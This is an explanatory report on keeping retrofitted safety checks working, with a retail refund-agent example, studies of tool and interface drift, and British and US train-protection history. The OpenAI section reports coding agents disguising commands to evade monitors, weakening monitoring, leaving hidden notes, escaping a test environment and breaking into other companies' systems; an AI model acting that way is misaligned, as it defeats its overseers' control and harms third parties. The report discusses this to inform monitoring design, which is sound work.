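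Fear and lack of time also delay the move to blocking. One reader of Berezin's article, who runs mail servers for family, worried that "quarantine" would make delivery problems worse and had no time to process the reports. The retailer's engineers may feel the same about their gate. Management should set a date for blocking when shadow mode begins and assign someone to read the log every week. If the gate is not ready by that date, the same person should explain which condition it failed and propose a new date.

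Blocking only a percentage of bad actions is a poor way to introduce blocking. DMARC allows this too, but Länge and colleagues advise against it because an attacker can get around it by sending more messages. If the refund gate blocked a random 10% of bad requests, a fraudster whose claim failed could resubmit it with a 90% chance of success. Turning on blocking for whole teams keeps the trial similarly small and fully protects those teams.

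### Removing exceptions

Exceptions can outlast the reasons for them. Websites can send browsers a content security policy, which lists the scripts that may run on a page. An exception called "unsafe-inline" allows scripts written directly into the page, including many that attackers insert. Report URI's *Ten years of web security* (2026) found it in 79,464 of 170,057 policies in June 2026, or about 47%.

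The figure somewhat overstates the danger, because modern browsers ignore "unsafe-inline" if the policy also marks approved scripts with a one-time code, and about a quarter of the policies do. But the policies on many of the remaining sites do little against the attack they are meant to stop.

Report URI's *10 Years of Web Security* (2026) explains why owners leave the exception in place. To remove it safely, they would need to know every inline script on every page, including those that suppliers added, and a wrong guess could break the site. Report URI recommends collecting that information with a report-only mode. It sells a service for this, but the advice is sound and applies equally to gates inside a company.

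Suppose the retailer exempts the nightly batch from one rule because some of its old orders lack a payment record. The retailer should write down the reason, the person responsible and an expiry date. Before that date, the gate can apply the rule to the batch in shadow mode to show how many orders still lack a record. If there are only 30 a night, staff could handle those by hand and end the exemption for the other 5,470 changes.

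### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI's internal monitoring is a large-scale example of review after the fact. In March 2026, the company reported monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic for signs that agents were acting against their users' or the company's intentions. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from custom or local setups. An AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session after it ended, including the agent's reasoning and commands. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes and aimed to make the review faster. The monitor had caught agents disguising commands to get past monitoring and trying to upload files to the public internet, but OpenAI had found no sabotage.

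Two events in July exposed the limits of OpenAI's safeguards. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a more serious incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services.

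OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) acknowledges that monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses in which models had tools. The 99.9% coverage figure from March was a share of coding traffic, so it could be accurate even if other categories of activity went unmonitored. Any coverage figure needs a clear statement of what it is a percentage of.

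The August changes involved people sooner. Small detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If a critical security boundary may have been crossed, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

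OpenAI has continued to revise the system. Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks testing the monitoring as it stood in July and found several new weaknesses, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI requires all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, to have a reviewer that can block actions, but that nothing automatically stopped two runs in which agents weakened the monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from late October, lists four automated layers that come before a person responds. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* named both monitoring and blocking safeguards.

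Review after the fact works best against harm that builds up slowly. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents had left one another notes on a hidden message board for months before the Hugging Face attack. A reviewer who read those notes even a week late could have raised the alarm in time, if the monitoring covered the agents involved.

Watching is much weaker against harm that takes seconds. Under OpenAI's August targets, up to an hour can pass between the system finding a problem and someone pausing the activity. In an hour, the retailer's agent makes 500 changes. If all were mistaken refunds averaging $60, the retailer would pay out $30,000, some of which it could recover. But a faulty script could refund 200,000 orders long before anyone read the alert.

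A planted-action test of such a system should therefore follow each action through to a human response. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of planted actions, a second program passes on 90% of those to reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 80% of what they receive. People would then act on only about 68% of the planted actions. The retailer should also record how long each response took, and count any that came after the payment went out as a failure to prevent it.

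## Keeping the check working as the software around it changes

A gate that passes its acceptance test can stop working a few months later even though nobody has altered it. Its rules refer to commands, fields and routes in other programs, and the engineers who maintain them will rename commands, change what fields mean and add routes. Some of these changes make the gate refuse legitimate work, and people soon complain. Others leave a rule with nothing to match, which is harder to notice because the rule raises no alarm and its log looks much like the log from a week with no violations.

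### How the refund rule fails

A switch from dollars to cents, as in the earlier example, makes the gate block almost every refund, so the retailer soon hears about it. The reverse change is more dangerous because the gate allows excessive refunds along with legitimate ones, so nobody complains. Suppose the gate compares each refund with the original payment, both in cents, and a new version of the agent interface sends the "amount" field in dollars. A $180 refund on the $120 coat arrives as 180, and the gate compares it with a payment of 12,000. The gate would then allow any refund on that coat up to $12,000.

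A new command can bypass the gate's existing rules. Suppose engineers add a bulk-refund command that accepts up to 500 orders. The gate has a rule for the old refund command but allows any command without one, so it would let the bulk refund through. At an average of $60 an order, one mistaken bulk refund could cost up to $30,000.

In the invented figures, the gate prevents $360,000 of losses a year. If bad refunds are spread evenly, about $108,000 of those losses would come through the agent interface. If the gate silently stopped working on that interface for 90 days, the retailer would lose about $27,000.

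### How often interfaces change

Software libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse, provide the longest record of interface drift. *Why and How Java Developers Break APIs* (2018) followed 400 Java libraries and frameworks for 116 days, looking for changes that broke compatibility with earlier versions. Of the changes it investigated, 39% could affect programs that used the library.

*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies of breaking changes. In a sample of 1,519 breaking changes from npm, a large collection of JavaScript packages, 68% altered what the code did but not the form of its commands. Such changes cause no error when developers build a program, and existing tools are much worse at finding them than at finding deleted or renamed commands.

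In one example from the review, Java copies certain fixed values from a library into each program that uses them. This could easily affect a gate. If the retailer lowered a refund limit in a shared library from $200 to $150, a gate that nobody had rebuilt would keep enforcing $200 and report no error.

Version numbers are an unreliable warning of breaking changes. By convention, a library's developers increase the first number when they break compatibility, but in Maven, the main collection of Java libraries, about one in five releases that leave that number unchanged also breaks a public interface. Most programs are unaffected because they use only a small part of each library, and one Maven study found that breaking changes affected just 7.9% of programs. The retailer can't assume its gate will be unaffected, because the gate depends on the refund commands themselves, and widely used commands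 break about as often as obscure ones.

The tools that AI agents use seem to change faster. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which servers publish each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped or replaced another 22.1%.

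Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the protocol's public registry. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51% had changed their description, packages or web address. About 41% had at least one change that kept the same identifiers, so a program that checked only names would not detect it. In 370 cases, the server's address moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but nothing in the registry distinguishes a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions, so a change in what a tool does may leave no trace there.

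A change can weaken a gate without breaking anything. Version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a tool server that runs commands on a computer, accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old request still worked, but a rule written for one shell might not hold in another. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) found 580 backward-compatible changes to tools' inputs across 604 releases of 39 server packages, and 412 of them let the tool accept something new. Most of the additions were minor, but at least 76 changes affected an input that controls what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs.

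The researchers also examined eight programs that connect agents to tools or scan those tools. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine prompted the user to approve a tool again after its inputs widened. Microsoft's VS Code, for example, ties approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the change.

A request can also change meaning while it waits for approval. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested two versions of GitHub's tool server with a request to create a code repository, leaving out the privacy setting. Version 1.4 makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. If someone approves the request under version 1.4 and engineers return to version 1.3 before it runs, the code becomes public. A refund that waits overnight for a supervisor carries a similar risk if the retailer updates its software that night.

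### Why undocumented behaviour matters

Programmers often learn how a system works by watching it, so they come to depend on undocumented behavior. Suppose the refund database has always returned an order's refunds with the newest last, though this isn't guaranteed, and the gate takes the running total from the last one. A database upgrade could change the sequence, and the gate would then read an old total and allow a second refund on the coat.

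Retrofitted checks are especially prone to this problem because their builders often have to connect them to parts of a system that were not meant for outside use. In a Maven study that Chen and colleagues cite, 11.6% of library updates broke something in the program that adopted them. For programs that used a library's internal commands, the figure was 20.6%.

Other programs will come to depend on the gate too. The team that runs the nightly batch might search the gate's refusals for the words "exceeds payment" and send those returns to a clerk. If the gate's engineers improve the wording, the returns will sit in the queue unassigned. The engineers usually can't prevent this, because they don't know which programs depend on which parts of the gate's behavior.

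### The compounding risk

Suppose the gate's rules depend on 20 interfaces, and each has a 2% chance every month of a change that breaks its rule. Each interface then has a 98% chance of getting through a month. A year without a break requires all 20 to get through all 12 months:

0.98^(20 × 12) = 0.98^240 ≈ 0.008

The chance is therefore about 0.8%, and the retailer should expect nearly five breaks a year. The 2% is invented but plausible. The Maven study found that 4.35% of updates to a library's next version broke the program that installed them, or about 2% a month for a library that releases every two months.

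| Monthly chance of a break, per interface | Chance of a year without a break, 4 interfaces | Chance of a year without a break, 20 interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 79% | 30% |
| 1% | 62% | 9% |
| 2% | 38% | 0.8% |

The calculation assumes that breaks are independent, so a break in one interface doesn't make a break in another more likely. Real changes tend to cluster. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the MCP registry for 89 days. Compounding the typical daily rate of change predicted that 35.8% of entries would change within 30 days, but only 11.9% did, because the same few servers kept changing. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes.

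That kind of clustering wouldn't help the retailer much. If four of its 20 interfaces each had a 10% monthly chance of a break and the other 16 never changed, the average would still be 2%, and the chance of a clean year would be 0.6%. The breaks would affect about three interfaces, compared with about four if the risk were spread evenly, which would make them slightly easier to watch.

The chance of a clean year changes much more when rules break together. If all 20 interfaces belonged to one program, and a bad release broke every rule at once, that chance would be 78%, but the bad release would disable the whole gate. The retailer's risk is somewhere between these cases, and in any of them it would be unwise to leave the gate alone for several years.

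### Refusing unknown actions

If the gate refuses every command it has no rule for, the new bulk-refund command fails the first time anyone uses it. The gate should also refuse unknown fields in a known command, since the extra input in Desktop Commander arrived inside an already approved command.

A gate that refuses any action it has no rule for can stop legitimate work. If a new command handled 600 refunds a day and the gate's engineers took two days to write a rule for it, 1,200 customers would wait. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue that refusals also show an organisation which rules are missing. The gate records each action it refuses, and a person then decides whether to define the action and allow it. They also argue that nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, because the model chooses them as it works.

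Their record of refusals has two features worth copying. It keeps one row per type of action, because a refused agent may retry thousands of times and fill the log. It also stores field names without their contents, since nobody has yet decided which contents are sensitive.

The reply is convincing only if somebody reads the refusals. Otherwise staff will press for a rule that allows everything, as many Claude Code users have in effect written for themselves. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a system in private pilots and give no figures for how much legitimate work it stopped. The retailer can avoid most of the delay by requiring a rule before a new command goes live, so that the check refuses only the commands somebody forgot to mention.

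A check that refuses unknown inputs still needs a rule for when a change to a known tool requires a new approval. Ameur and colleagues counted how many approvals different policies would have required for existing tools in their sample, which covered January 2025 to September 2026.

| When someone must approve the tool again | Approvals required | What the policy can miss |
|---|---|---|
| After any change to its definition | 2,004 | New behaviour behind an unchanged definition |
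| After any change to its accepted inputs | 1,197 | The same, and changes to its description |
| When it may accept something new | 645 | The same, and new behaviour that arrives with narrower inputs |
| When old requests may stop working | 617 | The 412 changes that let a tool accept more |

The third policy looks like the best compromise for a company with many tools, although Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that people who receive 645 requests could still approve them without reading. A retailer with 20 interfaces can probably review every change.

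### Versioned action definitions

An action definition states what a command does, which fields it takes and what each field means, including its units. If engineers edit the definition when the command changes, they can no longer tell what the old records mean. A log entry that reads "refund, amount 18000" could then be $180 or $18,000. In Oswal and Cadeddu's solution, engineers always publish a new version instead of editing the old one, and each log entry points to the version in force at the time.

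The same action may also have several names. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, gives the example of publishing data, which can appear as a typed command in one system, a tool call in another and a step in a hosted session in a third. Wang proposes translating them all into one stable vocabulary. The retailer could map a button on the console, a tool call by the agent and a line in a repair script to the single action "issue refund". The rule then refers to that action, and when a command is renamed, engineers update only the translation. They have to remember to do this, and a mistake in the translation affects every rule that uses the action.

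An approval can also record the software version it was given for. In one test, Kim and Kang had six requests waiting when the software version changed. Under the new version, three of those requests would have created something public instead of private. A policy that rejected any request from another version stopped all six. Kim and Kang's method, which examines what the new version would do with each request, stopped the three harmful ones and completed the rest. Their method requires someone to study each tool's source code, so the retailer would do better to cancel the few refunds waiting during an update and ask for approval again.

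### Contract tests

A contract test automatically checks that two programs still interpret the messages they exchange in the same way. The gate's engineers might supply a sample refund of $120 and require the gate to read it as $120. The test runs whenever either team changes its program, and a failure holds up the release. This would catch the switch from cents to dollars before it reached a customer.

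The test has to run the real command as well as read its description. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) notes that a server may advertise inputs that don't match the function behind them. Kim and Kang also found two versions of a Git tool with the same relevant description, but one created a file in response to a request that the other rejected.

Contract tests take time to write, and they slow down releases by other teams, who may resent waiting for tests they didn't ask for. Outside suppliers usually won't run them. The retailer could send sample refunds to the payment company's test service every night, but it would learn of a change only after the payment company had made it.

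Rechecking only the interfaces that changed most in the past saves effort but can miss many later changes. When Bharti tested this on the registry, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed later, since most of those had no history of such changes. Bharti instead recommends rechecking an entry whenever its text changes, with a periodic sweep of everything. The scanner's input needs checking too. In Bharti's own scanner, 4% of live verdicts referred to descriptions that were no longer current, and about half of those were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy.

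### Continuing planted tests

The retailer also needs to keep planting actions after the gate goes live. Each week, it could send an oversized refund, a duplicate and a legitimate refund through every route, using accounts it controls. The gate should allow the legitimate refund and refuse the other two. If a rule fails at a random time, a weekly test finds the failure after three and a half days on average. On the agent interface, finding the failure that soon would reduce the $27,000 loss to about $1,000.

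*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why tests are necessary even when nobody has installed a new version. The researchers recorded how 59 tools responded to a fixed set of requests, then repeated the requests over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently even though the researchers had held their version numbers constant. In a separate experiment, two altered tools passed every time because none of the recorded requests reached the part that had changed.

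The retailer's tests could have the same gap. If an engineer wrote the planted refunds two years ago, those refunds still use the old command. The gate will correctly block them while the agent sends real refunds through the new command. The planted requests should therefore come from the current console and agent. This takes more work than replaying a file, because an agent may phrase the same request differently each time.

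Counting refusals is easy to add. The gate should stop about 14 oversized refunds a day, and if these arrive independently, the chance of a day with none is about one in a million. About four of the 14 should come through the agent interface, so it will have a day with no refusals about five times a year by chance, but two such days in a row would justify a phone call. A fall in refusals could mean that the gate is no longer catching oversized refunds, or that customers and staff have stopped attempting them, so the retailer needs to plant one to find out which.

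### New versions of the AI model

The agent can change even if every interface stays the same. A new model may word its requests differently, look up more records before acting, or split one task into several commands. Suppose the gate holds any refund if the agent has opened another customer's account in the same session. The old model searched by order number, but the new one searches by surname and opens three accounts to find the right person, so the gate now holds ordinary refunds.

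The same change in tools also affects some models more than others. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on 201 tasks before and after five rounds of simulated updates. Three of the models scored about 7.2 out of 10 for task completion before the updates. Afterward, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6.8, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.2. An AI model did the scoring, and the tested models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

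A small edit to a tool's description can change an agent's sequence of actions. In one case, an agent had been finding trains from Beijing to Shanghai with a single search of both cities. After an update, the tool's description mentioned that station codes were available from another tool. The update didn't require a new approach, but the agent looked up the codes first and then searched only one station in each city, so it missed other trains.

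Any threshold the retailer set for one model may therefore be wrong for the next. If the classifier's false block rate rose from 0.4% to 1%, wrongly stopped actions would increase from 48 to 120 a day. Reviews would take about ten hours a day instead of a little over four, and tired reviewers would probably approve more bad actions. Before switching models, the retailer should run the new one in a test copy on a few thousand old customer messages, with the gate in shadow mode, and then repeat the planted tests. If the supplier allows it, the retailer should also keep the model version fixed so that it can choose when to switch.

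### A named owner

Someone has to read the refusals, update the definitions, investigate failed tests and approve the new thresholds. If this job belongs to everyone who works on the refund system, they will usually put it off to do work that customers have asked for. Google found that having a named, accountable person in each team mattered most when it introduced its deployment check, and teams still need that person once the check is running.

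If each of the five expected breaks takes an engineer three days to find and repair, repairs will take 15 days a year. Reading refusals for half an hour each working day will take about 16 more. The retailer's $100,000 annual budget for running the gate should cover this, but only if a manager gives the owner the time. The owner also needs the authority to delay a release that fails a contract test, and a deputy who has done the job at least once.

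## How railways added automatic braking to working networks

Automatic braking stops a train if, for example, it passes a red signal. Britain and the United States both added it to networks that had to keep running during the work. Britain chose a simple system for its riskiest signals and finished in 2003, about four years after making it compulsory. The United States required a more capable system, which took twelve years to put in place.

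### Britain's decision against full protection

British trains have had a warning system since the 1950s. As a train approaches a red or yellow signal, a horn sounds in the cab, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within two or three seconds. A distracted driver can press the button and still pass a red signal. The Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), a draft plan by a rail industry working group, records that drivers passed red signals 881 times in 1989, the peak year. Between 1985 and 1992, about 88% of such mistakes caused no damage and only 1% caused injuries or deaths.

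Full automatic train protection (ATP) monitors a train continuously and brakes it if the driver goes too fast or too far. In 1989, an inquiry into a crash at Clapham Junction in London recommended installing ATP on a large part of the network within five years. British Rail, the state-owned operator, doubted that the benefits would justify the cost, and the government was preparing to privatise the company. In 1994, British Rail decided not to fit ATP across the existing network, and the safety inspectorate agreed.

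*Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) criticises the calculations behind that decision. The studies left out catastrophes because there was no agreed way to value them. The deadliest recorded accident that ATP would have prevented had killed seven people, but British Rail admitted in its own report that one ten times worse was easy to imagine.

Riddington and colleagues redid the calculation for the line from London Paddington to Didcot. They simulated 25 years of accidents a thousand times, randomly varying when accidents happened and how many people each one killed or injured. ATP was worth its cost in more than half of the runs, whereas earlier studies had found it was not. Part of the difference may be that they valued a life at much more than the £1.34 million suggested by Railtrack, the company that took over the tracks. After the decision, two serious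 crashes happened on this line, at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999. They were the kind of event the earlier studies had left out, though they don't prove that the decision was wrong on the evidence of 1994.

### How TPWS stops a train

Railtrack developed a cheaper system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). At a signal, TPWS has two pairs of radio transmitters between the rails, which switch on when the signal is red.

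The first pair, called the train stop, is at the signal itself. If a train passes over it while the signal is red, the brakes come on whatever the train's speed. The train then needs enough room to stop before it reaches a junction or another train. A train travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of

d = v² / 2a.

TPWS was designed for trains that brake at 12% of the acceleration due to gravity, or about 1.18 metres per second squared. At that rate, a train needs about 136 metres to stop from 40 mph, 306 metres from 60 mph and 478 metres from 75 mph, not counting the distance it travels before the brakes come on. British signals usually have about 180 metres of clear track beyond them, so the train stop alone can stop a train within that distance from 40 mph but not from 60 mph.

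The second pair of transmitters, the overspeed sensor, deals with faster trains and is normally 15 to 450 metres before the signal. The first transmitter starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second before the timer runs out, the brakes come on. With a one-second timer and transmitters 20 metres apart, for example, the limit would be 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. The equipment on the train doesn't need data on the train's location or the speed limit, which helps to explain why TPWS was so much cheaper than ATP.

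This simple design measures speed at only one place, so a driver can pass the sensor slowly and then accelerate. The standard layout works up to about 75 mph. At about 100 of the riskiest sites, engineers added another sensor, typically 750 metres before the signal, which raises the limit to roughly 100 mph. Trains with weaker brakes get less protection. A joint public inquiry after the two crashes was concerned that TPWS was least effective where the risk was greatest, on fast trains with poor brakes.

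TPWS fails closed when it detects a fault at a modern colour-light signal that is showing red. It holds the previous signal at red too, so trains stop before they reach the fault. But it can fail open if something knocks a transmitter out of position without disconnecting it, because the system doesn't detect the fault and a train can pass unchecked.

### Choosing which signals to fit

Railtrack tested TPWS in 1997–98 and originally planned to fit it to about 20% of signals. The Railway Safety Regulations 1999 required it at all signals protecting junctions, at some speed restrictions, and at the buffers where station tracks end. Work sped up after the Ladbroke Grove crash that October. When the programme finished in 2003, engineers had fitted it to about 13,000 signals, or 42% of the total. The programme cost about £560 million, of which only £60 million went on equipment for trains.

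The extra signals probably added fairly little safety. A 1997 study estimated that fitting 15% to 18% of signals would remove 90% of the risk. That presumably means 90% of the risk TPWS could remove, since nobody expected it to prevent 90% of accidents. On that estimate, about 5,000 well-chosen signals would have provided nine-tenths of the benefit, and the other 8,000 the rest. The inquiry preferred to choose signals by individual risk assessment, but a rule covering every junction is easier to enforce and doesn't depend on engineers predicting which junction will have the next crash.

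Most of the 17,000 to 18,000 or so signals on plain track, where the main danger is running into the train ahead, still have no TPWS. In 2015, the Train Protection Strategy Group calculated that even if TPWS removed all the remaining risk at these signals, that would justify fitting it to at most about 630 of them, at £25,000 each. Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, could not identify any class of plain-track signals that was clearly worth fitting, so it fitted a small number individually.

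TPWS worked less well at speed restrictions. All trains approaching a red signal need to stop, so one speed limit suits most of them. The safe speed approaching a bend varies more from train to train, and TPWS often braked trains unnecessarily. In 2004–05, it braked trains at speed restrictions 59 times a month on average. By 2012–14 the average had fallen to 36, mainly because drivers had learned where to slow down.

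### How much TPWS reduced the risk

Published estimates of the benefit range from 60% to 88%, but they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Railtrack's forecast, 1999 | Accidents caused by passing red signals | About 65%, at about 20% of the cost of ATP |
| Evidence to the joint inquiry, 2001 | Accidents that a perfect ATP system would prevent | About 70% |
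| RSSB's recent strategy | Risk from red signals, speeding and hitting buffers | 60% |
| Train Protection Strategy Group, March 2001 to June 2009 | Risk from passing red signals, with all safety measures combined | 88% |

The 60% figure comes from *Train Protection Strategy* (2024) by RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body. The figure includes speeding, which TPWS checks in only a few places, so it is consistent with Railtrack's 65%.

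The 88% fall also includes the effects of the industry's work to reduce the number of red signals that drivers passed and its withdrawal of old Mark 1 carriages. The number of red signals passed fell from 674 a year just before Ladbroke Grove to 277 by mid-2009, or 41% of the earlier figure. If TPWS prevented 65% of the accidents that would otherwise have followed, the remaining risk would be 0.41 × 0.35, or about 14%, which is close to the 12% the group reported. The calculation is rough because the dates don't match exactly and TPWS itself may have made drivers more careful, but it shows that a 65% effect from TPWS is compatible with an 88% fall overall.

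Most of the improvement came early. Drivers passed 291 red signals in 2014 and, according to RSSB, 288 in the financial year 2023/24.

### Drivers who reset the brakes and carried on

After TPWS stops a train, the driver is supposed to speak to the signaller, who controls train movements in the area, before going further. Some drivers instead reset the system and drove on, which the industry calls "reset and continue". This is dangerous when the train has passed a red signal, because another train may be crossing the track ahead.

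By the end of 2014, TPWS had stopped 929 trains that had passed red signals without the driver braking. In 41 of these cases (4.4%), the driver reset the system and continued. The equipment failed to work properly much less often, in five of the 1,770 cases between January 2002 and April 2013 when it should have acted on a train that passed a red signal. Someone had wrongly removed a fuse in one case, the power had failed in another, the cab equipment was already switched off because of a known fault in two, and the fifth was unexplained.

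The cab display was part of the problem. The same light flashed whether the driver had passed a red signal, gone too fast or responded late to the older warning horn. No alarm sounded specifically for a red signal, and the panel's position varied between trains. After the driver pressed the reset button, the brakes released after a minute and the light went out. A driver could also release the brakes by switching the controls off and on again. In one operator's simulator, drivers often did not realise that TPWS had stopped them.

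Drivers also had reasons to ignore or hide these events. Many had experienced unnecessary braking, which can reduce trust much as repeated prompts cause approval fatigue. Reporting a stop led to an investigation and possibly discipline, and some drivers blamed the older warning system instead. One operator began checking the trains' data recorders every day and found many unreported stops. Their number then fell almost to zero. The recorders also showed where engineers had set up the trackside equipment badly, so the drivers' complaints were sometimes justified.

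The industry designed a new display with three lights. It shows which system applied the brakes and plays a spoken warning if the train has passed a red signal or exceeded the TPWS speed limit. Drivers can no longer release the brakes by switching the controls off and on. The display became compulsory for new trains, but the industry judged that replacing existing displays was not generally worth the cost. RSSB's *Retrofitting In-Cab TPWS* describes a model that estimates the benefit for each operator and fleet, so companies can decide for themselves.

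Of the 41 reset-and-continue events, 30 happened by the end of 2008 and 11 in the next six years. Better training and monitoring may explain much of the decline, since many older trains kept the old display.

### A temporary system that became permanent

The joint inquiry described TPWS as a quick and cheap stopgap, and expected a European system with full protection to start replacing it on a large scale within ten years. In 2015, the Train Protection Strategy Group was planning for TPWS to last another 25 to 35 years. RSSB's strategy says that the move to the European system will take at least 30 years and is not yet fully funded.

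TPWS made a full system harder to justify because, once TPWS had prevented most of the accidents, a full system could prevent only those that remained. Riddington and colleagues report that a 2002 industry review estimated that introducing full protection quickly would cost £75 million for each life saved. Similarly, in software, if a daily list of suspicious refunds catches most of the losses, the remaining losses may never justify building a proper gate, even if the gate would have been the better choice at the start.

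British law still aims for full protection. According to *Train protection systems*, guidance from the rail regulator ORR, TPWS is the minimum, and companies must install ATP where it is reasonably practicable. This gives the regulator a reason to keep asking for upgrades, but companies can still argue about whether the cost is reasonable.

Other decisions made sense for a short project but caused trouble later. The project team had a database of every TPWS installation, but people stopped using it when the work ended, and by 2015 there was no central record that a non-specialist could easily read. The assumption about brakes also became outdated. Some newer trains brake better than assumed, so their drivers have to slow down earlier than necessary, while many trains on the faster routes brake less well than assumed and can overrun. Adjusting an existing signal for weaker brakes would cost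 about £20,000, compared with £7,000 if engineers did it as part of a new signalling scheme. The group estimated that the benefits of adjusting every existing signal would be worth only about a tenth of the cost.

### Positive train control in the United States

Positive train control (PTC) is closer to Britain's ATP. Equipment on the locomotive receives speed limits and instructions about how far the train may go, and slows or stops the train if the driver does not obey them. By law, PTC must be designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into work zones, and movement through a switch in the wrong position.

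In 2004, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, told Congress that positive train control (PTC) would cost more than its direct safety benefits were worth. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, a 2018 briefing for members of Congress, links the later PTC requirement to a crash at Chatsworth, California, on 12 September 2008, when a commuter train hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Investigators believed the commuter train's driver had missed a red signal while texting. A law requiring PTC took effect just over a month after the crash.

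In 2009, the FRA estimated that PTC would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain, but bring only $90 million a year in safety benefits. It later raised the installation estimate to about $14 billion. PTC would fail the cost test that applies to most nuclear retrofits, but Congress had made it compulsory. The benefit estimate, like Britain's, relies on averages from past accidents and may understate the value of preventing a rare disaster. PTC also doesn't address trespassing or accidents at road crossings, which accounted for 95% of the 7,695 deaths on US railroads in the ten years to February 2016.

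The law based coverage on risk, requiring PTC only on main lines with regular passenger trains or with heavy freight traffic that included certain toxic chemicals. Railroads changed which lines qualified by moving chemical shipments to other routes, which reduced the expected requirement from about 70,000 miles of track to 60,000. That may have made some lines safer, but it also meant fewer miles had automatic braking.

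| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| October 2008 | Law requires PTC by the end of 2015 |
| October 2015 | Congress moves the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that have installed the equipment |
| End of 2018 | Four railroads have finished |
| March 2019 | 38 of the 227 pairs of railroads that need compatible systems have them working together |
| December 2020 | PTC is running on all 57,536 required miles |

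The US National Transportation Safety Board found that PTC could have prevented 22 accidents between 2008 and 2018. One was the December 2017 derailment of a passenger train near DuPont, Washington, on a line where the railroad was still installing PTC. The derailment killed three people and injured 57.

Some railroads already had simpler systems that might have helped sooner, but these had gaps. In 2013, a commuter train in New York entered a 30 mph curve at 82 mph and derailed, killing four people. Its automatic system enforced the distance between trains but did not limit speed on curves. In 2015, an Amtrak train in Philadelphia entered a 50 mph curve at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had automatic train control elsewhere but had left it off that stretch based on a risk analysis.

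Suppose a simple system takes four years to install and then prevents 65% of accidents, while a full one takes twelve years and then prevents 98%. If neither prevents anything until it is complete, and both are started at the same time, the simple system will have prevented more accidents in total until about year 28. Both countries gained some protection during installation, and PTC covers dangers that TPWS does not. The comparison still favours installing a basic check early, provided that somebody keeps working on the full one.

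### Making the systems work together

US trains often run on tracks that belong to another railroad. GAO's 2015 review *Positive Train Control* describes one large freight railroad that had to assess 260 "tenants", the railroads that use its tracks, for PTC. A train's equipment also has to keep working when the train crosses from one company's track to another's.

The law did not specify a technology, and the railroads mainly used three systems. One finds a train's position by satellite, while the other two use equipment on the track. *Positive Train Control* (Fleming, 2019), GAO testimony to the Senate, attributes the slow progress in connecting them mainly to software. By then, the railroads had installed the equipment they needed, but 31 of the 37 that had not finished called software a major or moderate challenge.

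In the Chicago area, the locomotives' computers ran out of memory because each had to store track data for its own railroad and every other railroad it visited. The supplier delivered an interim fix seven months late. It let the four largest freight railroads connect their systems, but the computers still could not hold the data for all the railroads using that technology. On the busy line between Washington and Boston, several suppliers had written software without a common specification, and even two railroads with the same supplier could have different versions. About 20 boundaries between railroads there needed more work.

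Scheduling added to the delay, because two railroads could not test together until both were ready. One commuter line near Chicago ran on its own tracks and those of four other railroads. The FRA also had to approve each railroad's safety plan, which could be 5,000 pages long and took an average of 331 days to review.

A company adding gates to several programs can avoid some of this by agreeing on formats first. If each department buys its own gate and decides later how the gates should exchange records, the company may have to test every pair. It should also count working connections separately from installed gates. In March 2019, the US railroads had all the necessary equipment on their trains and tracks, but only 17% of the required pairs worked together.

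### Costs after installation

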